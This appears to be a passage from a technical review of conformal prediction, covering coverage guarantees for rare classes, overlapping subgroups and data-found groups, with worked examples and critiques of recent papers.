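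*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaced the human participants with AI models that could read, see or hear the material. Separate thresholds again made the benefit less equal in all three tasks, which supports the original finding, but the sizes of the effects differed widely from the human results. For voices, the ratio with separate thresholds was 1.79, compared with 1.28 for people. For biographies it barely changed, from 1.07 to 1.08. The follow-up is not an independent replication with people.

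Liu and colleagues also compared five conformal methods on four tasks. In each task, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes, and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. Each trend rests on only five methods. For photographs and voices, the methods that merged similar demographic groups or kept all groups separate produced by far the most unequal benefits.

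How much set size matters depends on how people use the sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes between people who check their own judgement against the set and people who use the set to narrow their options. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates extreme versions of both, an expert who recognizes the right answer whenever it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If a group's sets grow from two answers to four while coverage rises from 80% to 90%, the expert's accuracy rises with coverage from 80% to 90%, but the guesser's falls from 40% to 22.5% because there are more answers to choose from. A doctor who uses a set to rule out dangerous conditions may have more to lose from low coverage than the online participants Cresswell and colleagues studied, some of whom saw each image for only a second.

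Prediction sets of equal size can also be less reliable for one group than for another. In the survey of medical services, using one threshold around a single forecast gave both groups intervals of the same length, but coverage was 5 points lower for white people. A user who trusts the stated 90% coverage could not tell this from the length of the interval.

Equalized coverage can also conflict with other definitions of fairness. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) asks for equal coverage among members of different groups who have the same true outcome, and finds that this requirement is generally incompatible with equalized coverage.

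Average set size can mislead when groups differ in composition. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men work in occupations that are easy to predict. If women's sets average two answers in easy occupations and six in hard ones, their overall average is 2.8. If men's sets average 1.5 and 5.5, their overall average is 4.7. Women have smaller sets overall but larger sets in both kinds of occupation. Gao and colleagues found many such reversals when they compared women and men at each level of education in US census data. For 2014, they found 94 large reversals, counting each combination of education level and coverage target separately. When they reweighted the data so that women and men had similar profiles of model predictions, only one large reversal remained. Equalizing the overall averages in data like these could therefore widen the gap between women and men with the same education.

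## What can be guaranteed when the rare thing is the answer?

Conformal prediction can guarantee the target coverage for every class of answer, however rare, if the calibration set contains enough examples of that class. With a 90% target, for example, the prediction sets for true hazards will include the class "hazard" at least 90% of the time on average. A class with too few examples has to go into every set, so the sets become uselessly large when many classes are rare. Several newer methods return smaller sets, but they do not guarantee coverage for each rare class.

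### Testing each candidate answer

In group-wise calibration, the system looks up the new input's group and uses that group's threshold. It cannot look up the true class because it is trying to predict it. Class-conditional calibration therefore computes a threshold q(y) for each class y from that class's calibration examples, as it would for a group. For a new input, it scores every candidate class and keeps each class y whose score is at most q(y).

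Suppose a camera system labels images of a railway crossing "clear" or "hazard", and each label's score is one minus the model's probability for that label. If the thresholds are 0.4 for "clear" and 0.95 for "hazard", the prediction set includes "clear" when its probability is at least 60% and "hazard" when its probability is at least 5%. An image with 90% for "clear" and 10% for "hazard" gets both labels.

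To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the new image shows a hazard. Its prediction set contains "hazard" exactly when the score for "hazard" is no higher than q(hazard). Among images of hazards, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the set contains "hazard" with probability at least 1−α. The threshold for "clear" affects only whether the set also contains that wrong answer.

If the operator treats every set that contains "hazard" as an alarm, coverage of the hazard class is the share of hazards that raise an alarm, which doctors call sensitivity. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, which depend on how well the model separates the classes. Suppose 1% of images show hazards, and the alarm sounds for 90% of those and for 20% of the clear images. Then only 4.3% of alarms are real. Among the images that raise no alarm, about one in 800 shows a hazard.

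### What one threshold does to a rare class

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that reads head CT scans with 90% average coverage. Its prediction sets list common conditions such as concussion but never include intracranial haemorrhage, which can be fatal.

Real data produce failures nearly this severe. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested 15 public datasets with two classes each. They used seven types of model, three treatments of the models' probabilities and ten random splits, with a 90% target:

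| | One threshold | Threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the rare class, average of all datasets | 30.5% | 92.2% |
| Truck failures (1.7% of records, gradient-boosted models) | 0.8% | 89.8% |
| Credit defaults (22.1% of records) | 57.7% | 90.3% |
| Average answers per set | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Sets with no answer or both answers | 12.5% | 38.3% |

With one threshold, coverage was also 4.0% for dangerous seismic events in mines and 7.6% for defective software modules. In nine of the datasets, the rare class makes up less than 10% of cases, so average coverage can reach 90% even if the rare class is never covered. For credit defaults, the earlier limit α/π allows coverage as low as 55%, and measured coverage was only three points higher.

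Coverage of failures is low because of the common threshold. A good model gives most working trucks a probability near 100% for "no failure", so their scores are near zero and the threshold is too. If the threshold is 0.02, a set includes "failure" only when the model is at least 98% sure of it. Many uncertain cases then get an empty set. Singh and colleagues refer these cases to a human, so coverage of 0.8% does not mean that 99% of failures would go unnoticed.

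The average set sizes understate the drawback of separate thresholds. They imply that these thresholds raised the share of sets containing both answers from about 8% to 37%, and in a two-class problem such a set rules out neither answer.

Singh and colleagues also tried an ordinary classifier that predicts the rare class whenever its probability exceeds 1/11, assuming that a missed case costs ten times as much as a false alarm. It caught 80% of rare cases without referring any to a human, though with no guarantee. Their cost comparison is less reliable. This classifier never uses human review, so its cost should not depend on the cost of review, but they report it as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another.

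*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) reports the same pattern in drug discovery. A single threshold reached 90% coverage overall, but coverage of the rare class was 64.8% for entry into the brain, 38.9% for a laboratory measure of toxicity and 4.2% for toxicity in clinical trials. Using a separate threshold for each class restored the target coverage with modestly larger prediction sets.

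Classes that are not rare can also have low coverage. Ding and colleagues calibrated one threshold on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Coverage averaged 89.8%, but was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

### The cost of many rare classes

A class, like a group, needs at least ⌈1/α⌉−1 calibration examples for a finite threshold. If a group has too few, only its own members get sets that contain every answer, but a class with too few appears in everyone's set. With eight calibration images of hazards and a 90% target, the alarm at the railway crossing would sound for every image.

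Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes and 10,000 calibration examples, an average of ten per class. A 90% coverage target for each class requires at least nine examples per class. By chance, about 333 classes will have eight or fewer, and every prediction set will have to include all of them. A 95% target requires at least 19 examples per class, and about 993 classes will have fewer.

Ding and colleagues measured almost exactly this on ImageNet. With an average of ten calibration examples per class and a 90% target, using a separate threshold for each class produced sets averaging 354 answers, compared with 1.9 for a single shared threshold. With twice as much data, only about two classes should have an infinite threshold, but the average set still contained 23 answers because many finite thresholds were too high.

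### Clustering similar classes

Ding and colleagues proposed clustered calibration, in which classes with similar scores share a threshold:

1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarize each class by several percentiles of its scores, such as the 50th, 60th and 90th.
3. Group classes with similar percentiles, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold per cluster from the scores of all its classes.
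5. For classes with too few examples to cluster, use a threshold computed from the whole second part.

This guarantees the target coverage on average within each cluster. Each class in the cluster has coverage of at least 1−α−ε, where ε is the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. If ε is 0.05 and the target is 90%, every class in the cluster has at least 85% coverage. In practice, ε is unknown. The classes in step 5 have no guarantee of their own.

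The experiments covered ImageNet and three other image collections, including iNaturalist, where some classes are much rarer than others. In each cell below, the first figure is the average distance between a class's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of answers per set:

| Dataset and average calibration examples per class | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
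|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 10 | 5.2; 1.9 | 7.7; 354.4 | 4.9; 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2; 1.9 | 5.4; 23.0 | 3.9; 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2; 1.9 | 2.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.7 |
| iNaturalist (663 classes), 10 | 7.0; 3.1 | 8.7; 469.4 | 6.9; 3.1 |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0; 3.2 | 4.8; 55.3 | 5.3; 3.8 |

The distance counts coverage above the target as well as below it. A class that appears in every set contributes ten points, so 7.7 is not a measure of missed answers. Clustering clearly helps on ImageNet with 20 or more examples per class, but on iNaturalist with ten it barely differs from using a single threshold.

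Ding and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each class when even the rarest class has about 100 examples, and clustering the classes when they average 20 to 75 examples. When most classes have fewer than ten, they consider a single threshold for all classes the only practical option, unless α is large.

### Averaging over classes

Macro-coverage is the average of the class-conditional coverages, with every class weighted equally. If 99% of images are clear and 1% show hazards, with coverage of 95% on clear images and 5% on hazards, average coverage is 94.1% but macro-coverage is 50%.

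*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* introduced this measure and a score that divides the model's probability for a class by how common the class is. A species that makes up 0.1% of photographs and gets a probability of 2% then ranks above one that makes up 5% and gets 50%. Ordinary split conformal prediction with this score guarantees only average coverage, although macro-coverage tends to improve.

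Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, supply the missing guarantee. With K classes, their procedure is:

1. Give each class a total weight of 1/K and divide it equally among the class's calibration examples.
2. If a class has no calibration examples, assign its weight to an infinite score.
3. Let Δ be the largest weight of any single example.
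4. Use the smallest score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1−α+Δ. This one threshold applies to every class.

The correction Δ is needed because swapping a new example with a calibration example from the same class can move that much weight. In the example with 1,000 classes, Δ is at most 0.001, so a 90% target requires the weighted 90.1st percentile. The threshold is finite if fewer than 100 classes are absent from the calibration set, whereas separate thresholds would put 333 classes in every prediction set.

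The weaker guarantee, 90% macro-coverage, can still hold when 100 of the 1,000 classes have zero coverage, and a hazard could be one of those classes.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 857 iNaturalist species, with about six calibration examples per species and a 90% target:

| Method | Macro-coverage | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, ordinary score | 89.4% | 10.1 |
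| One threshold, adjusted score | 89.8% | 7.2 |
| Separate thresholds | 94.0% | 206.4 |
| Weighted threshold, ordinary score | 90.1% | 11.3 |
| Weighted threshold, adjusted score | 90.1% | 7.5 |

One threshold almost reaches the target here because the species are fairly evenly represented. The second dataset, Pl@ntNet, has 330 plant species, and the most common is 100 times as common as the rarest. For 95% macro-coverage, the weighted threshold with the adjusted score needed 4.4 answers per set, while separate thresholds returned 263.

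The user can also give some classes more weight. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave each of the 33 rarest plants ten times the weight of each other plant, so the 33 together had 53% of the total weight. With the ordinary score and 90% average coverage, a single threshold reached only 65.6% weighted coverage, so coverage of the rare plants may have averaged as little as 35%. The weighted method reached 90% weighted coverage. Its guarantee implies an average of at least 81% for the 33 plants, but no minimum for any one of them.

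### Borrowing from related diagnoses

A label hierarchy offers another way to group classes. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares hierarchies with clusters based on scores. It concludes that clusters suit conformal prediction better, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

Hierarchies can help when classes are too rare to cluster. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) predicted the main diagnosis of intensive-care patients from their admission notes. They gave each diagnosis with at least ten calibration records its own threshold. For rarer diagnoses, they used a threshold computed from all records in the same group, such as diseases of the same body system. This works even for diagnoses absent from the calibration set.

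Common diagnoses keep their class-conditional guarantee, but rare ones get no individual guarantee. In one illustration, a group of 32 calibration patients includes three with rheumatic chorea and 29 with one of two more common heart conditions. Chorea makes up 9% of the group, so the group could meet a 90% coverage target even if chorea's coverage were zero.

Papaioannou and colleagues say the guarantee for rare diagnoses applies to the group as a whole. This would hold if every diagnosis in the group used the shared threshold. But the two more common conditions use their own thresholds, which may give each only 90% coverage. If each had 90% coverage and chorea had none, coverage for the whole group would be about 82%.

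They tested three datasets, each with 1,000 calibration records and a 90% target, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Each cell gives macro-coverage and the average number of diagnoses per set:

| Method | 356 diagnoses | 423 diagnoses | 1,054 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 55.1%; 12.0 | 66.6%; 17.0 | 61.7%; 27.9 |
| Clustered thresholds | 55.2%; 12.0 | 66.5%; 16.9 | 61.7%; 27.8 |
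| Grouped by severity | 60.2%; 17.0 | 67.0%; 18.4 | 64.0%; 33.9 |
| Grouped by body system | 65.5%; 33.2 | 71.8%; 31.0 | 67.0%; 67.8 |
| Most probable diagnoses, up to a total of 90% | 64.1%; 17.3 | 70.2%; 21.9 | 64.5%; 34.6 |

Clustering made almost no difference, because nearly all diagnoses were too rare to cluster. Grouping by body system gave the highest macro-coverage. The last method came within 2.5 points of it with much smaller sets, but it has no coverage guarantee. It rescales the model's probabilities and adds diagnoses in order until their combined probability reaches 90%.

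All these figures are far below 90%, partly because many diagnoses never appeared in the calibration set. The averages also include diagnoses with no test records, which may lower them further. Among diagnoses with one to nine calibration records, grouping by body system gave 78–83% coverage, compared with 72–79% for a single threshold.

Equal-weight macro-coverage would be impractical here. Between 40% and 70% of the diagnoses were absent from the calibration set, so a 90% guarantee would require sets that contain every diagnosis. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the user reduce the weight of absent classes after counting them, but the guarantee then provides little assurance of coverage for those classes.

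Papaioannou and colleagues also report macro-coverage of only 24–39% for class-conditional calibration. Their version never predicts a diagnosis that is absent from the calibration set, whereas the standard rule includes such a diagnosis in every prediction set. The low figures therefore do not contradict the guarantee.

### Penalizing common answers

Liu, Huang and Ong (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, keep one threshold and change the score. They add a penalty to a common class's score when the model ranks that class below a chosen position. Common classes then enter fewer prediction sets, so the threshold has to rise to maintain average coverage, and the sets include more rare classes. A softer version makes the penalty proportional to how common the class is.

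The usual guarantee on average coverage still holds. By a second theorem, there is some cut-off rank for which the coverage gap between common and rare classes is no larger than with the original score. This result is weak as stated, because setting the cut-off to the number of classes removes the penalty and leaves the gap unchanged.

On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalty reduced this gap from 2.18 points to 1.11 and the average set size from 36.4 answers to 34.0. The reported uncertainty on the 2.18-point gap is ±1.21 points, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

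The softer version reduced the gap across individual classes from 19.0 points to 15.9, with prediction sets of similar size. One ImageNet test set had only about two images per class, and the other had about eight. If the gap is the average distance from the target, as in Ding and colleagues' experiments, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 9 to 15 points even with exactly 90% coverage in every class, so much of the measured gap may be noise.

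### Protecting a few named hazards

Often only a few classes are dangerous, and an operator can guarantee coverage for each of them without calibrating every class separately. Ding and colleagues note that group-wise calibration also works when the true label helps define the group. A hospital with 1,000 diagnoses, five of them emergencies, can therefore give each emergency its own threshold and calibrate the other 995 together.

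At a 90% target, this guarantees 90% sensitivity for each emergency and 90% average coverage for the remaining diagnoses. The emergencies can add at most five answers to any prediction set. Each emergency needs only nine calibration examples, but with nine, its sensitivity would be below 80% for about 13% of calibration sets.

The proof applies to each threshold separately, so the hospital can also set a stricter target for the emergencies alone. Guaranteeing 99% sensitivity requires at least 99 examples of each emergency and will usually cause more false alarms.

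## Can one guarantee hold for many overlapping subgroups at once?

If the user lists the groups before calibration, a conformal method can guarantee the target coverage in every group, even when an input belongs to several. The method fits one threshold rule to all the groups together. The guarantee does not automatically extend to the overlap between two groups. Newer methods search the data for groups with low coverage, but most of the evidence that they protect those groups is experimental.

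### One patient, two thresholds

Suppose a hospital forecasts how many hours each patient will stay, and the score is the size of the error. Forecasts are less accurate for patients over 80 and for patients with diabetes, and least accurate for patients who are both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that errors in each category are uniform between zero and a maximum:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Largest error |
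|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 10 hours |
| Diabetic only | 30% | 24 hours |
| Over 80 only | 10% | 30 hours |
| Both | 10% | 50 hours |

With plenty of data and a 90% target, the over-80s as a group need a threshold of 40 hours and the diabetics need 30. An 85-year-old with diabetes belongs to both groups. If such patients get the 30-hour threshold, coverage for the over-80s falls to 80%. If they get the 40-hour threshold, coverage is 90% for the over-80s but 95% for the diabetics, whose intervals are then wider than necessary.

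For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among the groups that contain the patient. This keeps the coverage guarantee for every group, but the thresholds can be larger than necessary. Patients with neither condition would get the population threshold of 22.4 hours, although their errors never exceed 10 hours. The average threshold would be 28.2 hours.

A separate threshold for each of the four categories would average only 18.2 hours and give each category 90% coverage. But the number of categories multiplies with each added attribute. In the earlier example, sex, age band, ethnic group and make of scanner produced 240 combinations.

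### Adding up a threshold

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise called batch multivalid conformal prediction. Each group has a weight, and an input's threshold is the sum of the weights of the groups that contain it. With everyone counted as a group, the hospital's threshold is

q(x) = β₀ + β₁·[over 80] + β₂·[diabetic],

where a bracket equals 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it does not. The example with 240 combinations needs only 17 weights, one for each sex, age band, ethnic group and make of scanner.

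The weights come from quantile regression, which fits a percentile in the way that ordinary regression fits a mean. It minimizes the pinball loss, which for a score s and a threshold q is

- (1−α)(s−q) if s is at or above q;
- α(q−s) if s is below q.

With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for a threshold one hour too low and 0.1 for a threshold one hour too high. Minimizing the average loss therefore places the threshold where about a tenth of the scores lie above it.

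The same balance holds inside every group. Suppose a group has *N* calibration examples and, after the fit, *a* of their scores lie above their thresholds, *b* lie below and *e* lie exactly on them. A tiny change in the group's weight moves only the thresholds of its members.

1. Raising the weight saves 1−α per unit for each of the a scores above and costs α for each of the other b+e. The fit already minimizes the loss, so the saving cannot exceed the cost: (1−α)a ≤ α(b+e). Rearranged, this is a ≤ αN.
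2. Lowering the weight saves α for each of the b scores below and costs 1−α for each of the other a+e. The saving again cannot exceed the cost: αb ≤ (1−α)(a+e). Rearranged, this is a+e ≥ αN.

The group's miscoverage in the calibration data, a/N, is therefore between α − e/N and α. The e examples that the fit passes exactly through are called interpolated points, and when scores are continuous, a fit with d weights has at most d of them. With three weights and 500 diabetics in the calibration set, the fit misses between 9.4% and 10% of the diabetics. The same argument applies to each weight, so these bounds hold for all the groups at once, with each group's own e and N.

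In the hospital example with unlimited data, the fitted weights are 8.88 hours for everyone, 19.92 more for patients over 80 and 13.20 more for diabetics:

| Patients | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.88 hours | 88.8% |
| Diabetic only | 22.08 hours | 92% |
| Over 80 only | 28.80 hours | 96% |
| Both | 42.00 hours | 84% |

Half of the over-80s have diabetes, so coverage for the over-80s is the average of 96% and 84%, which is 90%. A quarter of the diabetics are over 80, so coverage for diabetics is three quarters of 92% plus a quarter of 84%, which is also 90%. Coverage for all patients is 90% too. The average threshold is 18.1 hours, about a third lower than with the largest-threshold rule.

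Older diabetics have only 84% coverage because their errors are larger than the sum of the two separate effects. The guarantee for the over-80s still limits their miscoverage to α/π = 20%, because they make up half of that group. If the hospital wants 90% coverage for them, it has to add "over 80 and diabetic" to the list. The fourth weight raises their threshold to 45 hours, and all four categories then have 90% coverage.

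### Including the new example in the fit

The balance holds for the examples used in the fit, which do not include a new patient. A fit with more weights follows the calibration scores more closely, so new scores land above the threshold more often. Suppose 100 calibration examples fall into ten non-overlapping groups of ten. For a 90% target, quantile regression can set each group's threshold at its ninth smallest score, and coverage of a new member is then 9/11, or about 82%.

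Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found this shortfall in simulations. The plain regression of Jung and colleagues had noticeably low coverage when the number of weights was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration examples. Their remedy is to include the new example in the fit:

1. For a candidate answer, compute the score it would have for the new input.
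2. Add this score to the n calibration scores and fit the weights to all n+1.
3. Keep the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold for the new input.

When the candidate is the true answer, the n+1 examples are exchangeable and the fit treats them all alike. Among these examples, at most a fraction α of any group's members have scores above their thresholds. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so the probability that it belongs to the group and is not covered is at most α times the probability that it belongs to the group. Coverage in the group is therefore at least 1−α, for any distribution and any sample size. If the list contains only the group "everyone", the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

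For continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues also prove an upper limit. In a group with share π, coverage is at most

1−α + d/((n+1)π).

For the hospital's three groups and 999 calibration examples, coverage of the over-80s is between 90% and 91.5%. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration examples, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of inputs can exceed the target by at most 2 points. With 1,000 examples the limit is 20 points, which is uninformative because a 90% target can be exceeded by only 10. The limit is cautious because it allows for all d interpolated points falling in the same group. Listing too many groups makes the prediction sets wide but doesn't lower coverage. Once there are as many independent weights as examples in the fit, the fit can match every score exactly and the method returns every possible answer.

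Randomization removes the excess. The regression can give each example a number η, which is −α if the score lies below its threshold, 1−α if it lies above, and somewhere between the two if it lies exactly on it. These numbers sum to zero within every group, which is the exact form of the balance derived above. The method draws a random number U, uniform between −α and 1−α, and keeps a candidate if its η is below U. It therefore keeps the true answer with probability 1−α−η. Since η averages zero in every group, each group's coverage is exactly 1−α. However, two identical patients can get different sets, which a doctor may dislike.

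### Calibration luck and computing time

Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets. Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds with high probability for the calibration set the user actually has, but it requires assumptions about the scores. Its error limit also shrinks roughly like 1/n^(1/4), so halving the limit takes about 16 times as many examples. In the simulations, the coverage of Gibbs and colleagues' method also stayed close to the target across calibration sets, though they do not prove this.

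Knowing the group sizes can reduce how much coverage varies with the random draw of calibration examples. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reweights the calibration examples so that each group's share matches its known share of the population. For a single common threshold and a large calibration set of n examples, this lowers the variance of coverage by π(1−π)D²/n, where π is the group's share of the population and D is the difference in coverage between the group and everyone else. In the hospital example, the common threshold covers 60% of the over-80s and 98% of other patients. Knowing that exactly 20% of patients are over 80 would cut the variance by a quarter, as much as adding about a third more labelled examples. The drawback is that average coverage no longer has an exact lower limit, only one that approaches the target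 as n grows.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that η never falls as a candidate answer's score rises, so one can search for a single cut-off instead of fitting a regression for every candidate. For a plain list of groups, their software fits the calibration data once and then makes a small update for each new input. The time this takes depends much more on the number of groups than on the number of examples. The plain regression still needs less computation in use, since it only adds up the weights.

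### Groups that depend on the answer

The groups listed so far are defined by inputs. A moderator of online comments might also need good coverage among toxic comments that mention a religion and among those that mention women. These groups overlap, and membership depends on the true answer as well as the input.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) combines the summed threshold with the idea behind class-conditional calibration. Each candidate answer gets a threshold equal to the sum of the weights of the groups the input would belong to if that answer were true. The name contrasts Kandinsky's overlapping circles with the separate rectangles in Mondrian's paintings.

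Their main version fits one regression to the calibration data and uses it for every new input. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration draw, coverage in each group differs from the target by at most

(1/π)·(C√(d/n) + d/n + max(α, 1−α)·√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)),

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This limit shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had already proved that no method can improve on this rate in general, as Bairaktari and colleagues point out. The limit is not yet a figure that a user could quote, however. For a group with a 10% share, 10,000 calibration examples and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 27 percentage points.

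A second version includes the new example in the fit, as Gibbs and colleagues do. Its error, averaged over calibration sets, shrinks like d/n, but it needs at least one new regression per input and sometimes one per candidate answer.

The method also allows partial membership when the system cannot observe the group. In one experiment, the researchers predicted the incomes of people in 31 US states without telling the predictor which state each person lived in. A separate model estimated the probability of each state, and these probabilities replaced the ones and zeros in the threshold. With 4,000 calibration examples per state, the method came closest to the target on average and had the smallest gap between states. The theorem assumes that the membership probabilities are known exactly, so the evidence for using estimated probabilities is experimental. In the version that estimated membership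 from only the predictor's output and the answer, the prediction sets grew as the researchers added states.

The toxic-comment experiment used 16 overlapping groups, each defined by one of eight demographic attributes and by whether the comment was toxic. The method came closest to the target coverage with more than about 500 calibration examples per group on average. With 250 per group, class-conditional calibration did better, although it uses only two groups.

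Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, also allow groups that the system cannot observe at prediction time, as long as they are recorded in the calibration data. Their method can tilt or stretch the prediction set as well as resize it, whereas a threshold can only enlarge or shrink a fixed shape. This matters when the answer has several parts, such as blood pressure and heart rate, whose errors rise and fall together. They prove that the mean squared coverage error approaches the best that the chosen family of shapes allows, which is a weaker guarantee than a lower limit on coverage at a given sample size.

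### Neighbours and types of error

When nobody knows which groups to list, one can use localized conformal methods, which give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. A typical weight is exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

Simply centring these weights on the new input breaks the average guarantee. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, explain that some kinds of input then get too much influence overall and others too little. One repair adjusts the target level. Another, called randomly localized conformal prediction, centres the weights on a random point near the new input. Both restore the average guarantee, but pointwise coverage only approaches the target, and only under further assumptions. Min and colleagues trace the remaining gap to errors in the score,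 the limited size of the calibration sample and the mismatch between the neighbourhood and the input. A smaller neighbourhood reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer relevant examples.

Interval width can be a serious problem. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the method assigns the new example's own weight to an infinite score, so with a 90% target, the interval is infinite whenever that weight exceeds 10% of the total. This happens easily when inputs have many features, because even the nearest examples may be far away.

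Zhang and Candès (2026), in *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, look for inputs with similar errors instead of similar features. They model errors as coming from a few types, or clusters, and estimate the probability that each input belongs to each type. For a new input, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a type m times, using the new input's probabilities, and count how often each type comes up.
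2. Weight every calibration example by the probability that it would have produced the same sequence of draws.
3. Set the threshold at the weighted percentile of the calibration scores, with the new example's own weight at infinity.

Suppose a model forecasts votes in US counties, and a new county has an 80% probability of being "rural" and a 20% probability of being "urban". Ten draws from these probabilities might give eight rural and two urban. A calibration county with the same probabilities then counts 4,096 times as much as one with the probabilities reversed, regardless of how much its income or population differs from the new county's.

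If the function that assigns these probabilities is fixed in advance, coverage given the counts from step 1 is at least 1−α for any exchangeable data, so average coverage is also at least 1−α. Coverage for one particular county approaches the target only if m is large and the model of error types is correct, which the user cannot fully check.

### The Communities and Crime comparison

Both teams tested their methods on a dataset of US communities and their violent crime rates. Gibbs and colleagues used a few features, including the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and calibrated on 650 communities. Their threshold depends on these percentages instead of group membership. The guarantee therefore applies to weighted averages, in which a community that is 40% Black counts four times as much as one that is 10% Black.

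Over 200 random splits, the method reached the 90% target for all four weightings, while split conformal prediction reached it only for the plain average. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest percentage of each racial group. This improvement was observed in the experiment but not guaranteed, because those groups were not on the list.

To adapt to the remaining features, the researchers added a smooth function to the threshold, with a penalty that kept it from matching every score. The penalty also makes coverage miss the target in some neighbourhoods. The researchers used the fit to estimate the size of these errors, and the estimates showed low coverage in communities with older residents and high coverage in those with high incomes. A user can make such estimates to learn roughly where the method falls short before relying on it.

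Zhang and Candès used 99 features and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to compare split conformal prediction, the method of Gibbs and colleagues, randomly localized conformal prediction and their own method. All four had average coverage close to 90%. On the worst slice of the input space, the lowest-coverage region between two parallel planes, coverage was about 80% for split conformal prediction and close to 90% for the others.

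Of the three methods that did well on the worst slice, only posterior conformal prediction kept its intervals about as long as those of split conformal prediction. This is plausible, because a better rule can shorten intervals where the model is accurate and lengthen them where it is not. In the hospital example, a common threshold is 22.4 hours, while the summed threshold averages 18.1 hours. But none of the methods has a proven guarantee for the worst slice, and this comparison covers one dataset and comes from the inventors of posterior conformal prediction. They also replaced any infinite interval with a finite one based on the largest test error, so the reported lengths are too short for any method that produced infinite intervals.

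### Groups found from data

Coverage can be low for a combination of attributes even when it looks adequate for each attribute separately. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an artificial diagnosis task in which the hard cases were women labelled "red" and men labelled "blue". Hard cases made up half of each sex and half of each colour, so checking either attribute alone did not reveal the low coverage.

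FAREG trains a neural network to find a group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum size. The network gives each calibration example a probability of membership. FAREG draws several groups from these probabilities and calibrates a threshold on each. A new input's prediction set combines the ordinary set with the sets from all these thresholds.

In the artificial task, FAREG was the only method that reached 90% coverage for the hidden group at every sample size from 500 to 4,000. An older method that searched for pairs of attributes also exceeded 90% at 500 examples, but with considerably larger prediction sets. FAREG also reached the target on 12,960 nursery-school applications, where the researchers had made one group hard to predict by adding noise to its labels. Because the researchers created the difficult group in both tests, the results show that the search can find a strong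 pattern but don't establish that it would find every weak one. Training took 161 seconds with 2,000 examples, and the remaining steps took less than one second.

The combined sets have at least the target coverage on average, because they always include the ordinary set. Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that guarantees the target coverage in the groups the network finds. This second guarantee is less certain, because the algorithm finds the groups and sets their thresholds on the same calibration examples, so the proof for groups fixed in advance does not apply. Reusing the examples probably makes the sets larger, since the network looks for examples with high scores.

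Combining the sets also means that the hardest group can enlarge everyone's prediction sets. Zhong and colleagues raise this objection in their work on stochastic grouping, which replaces each score with its percentile among the scores expected for that input. On intensive-care records, they found that several methods that improved subgroup coverage often produced much larger sets.

Stochastic grouping estimates the expected scores by mixing a small number of learned error patterns, much as posterior conformal prediction mixes types of error. It needs no group labels at prediction time. In the experiments, it narrowed the coverage gaps between subgroups, and its prediction sets were smaller than those of competing methods or about the same size. However, only its average coverage is guaranteed.

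## How is worst-subgroup coverage tested?

An engineer can test coverage for a subgroup chosen in advance by counting how often the prediction sets contain the true answer in fresh data from that group. Measuring coverage for the worst of many subgroups is harder, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. When no subgroups are specified, some recent tests train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the true answer. These tests can show that coverage varies between inputs, but not that it is the same everywhere, and they miss failures on kinds of input that are rare in the test data.

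### One named group

To estimate its tissue classifier's coverage on images from one make of scanner, the hospital needs labelled images from that make that were not used in training, calibration or choosing the group. If the images are independent, the number out of n whose prediction sets contain the true label follows a binomial distribution, with the group's coverage as the success probability.

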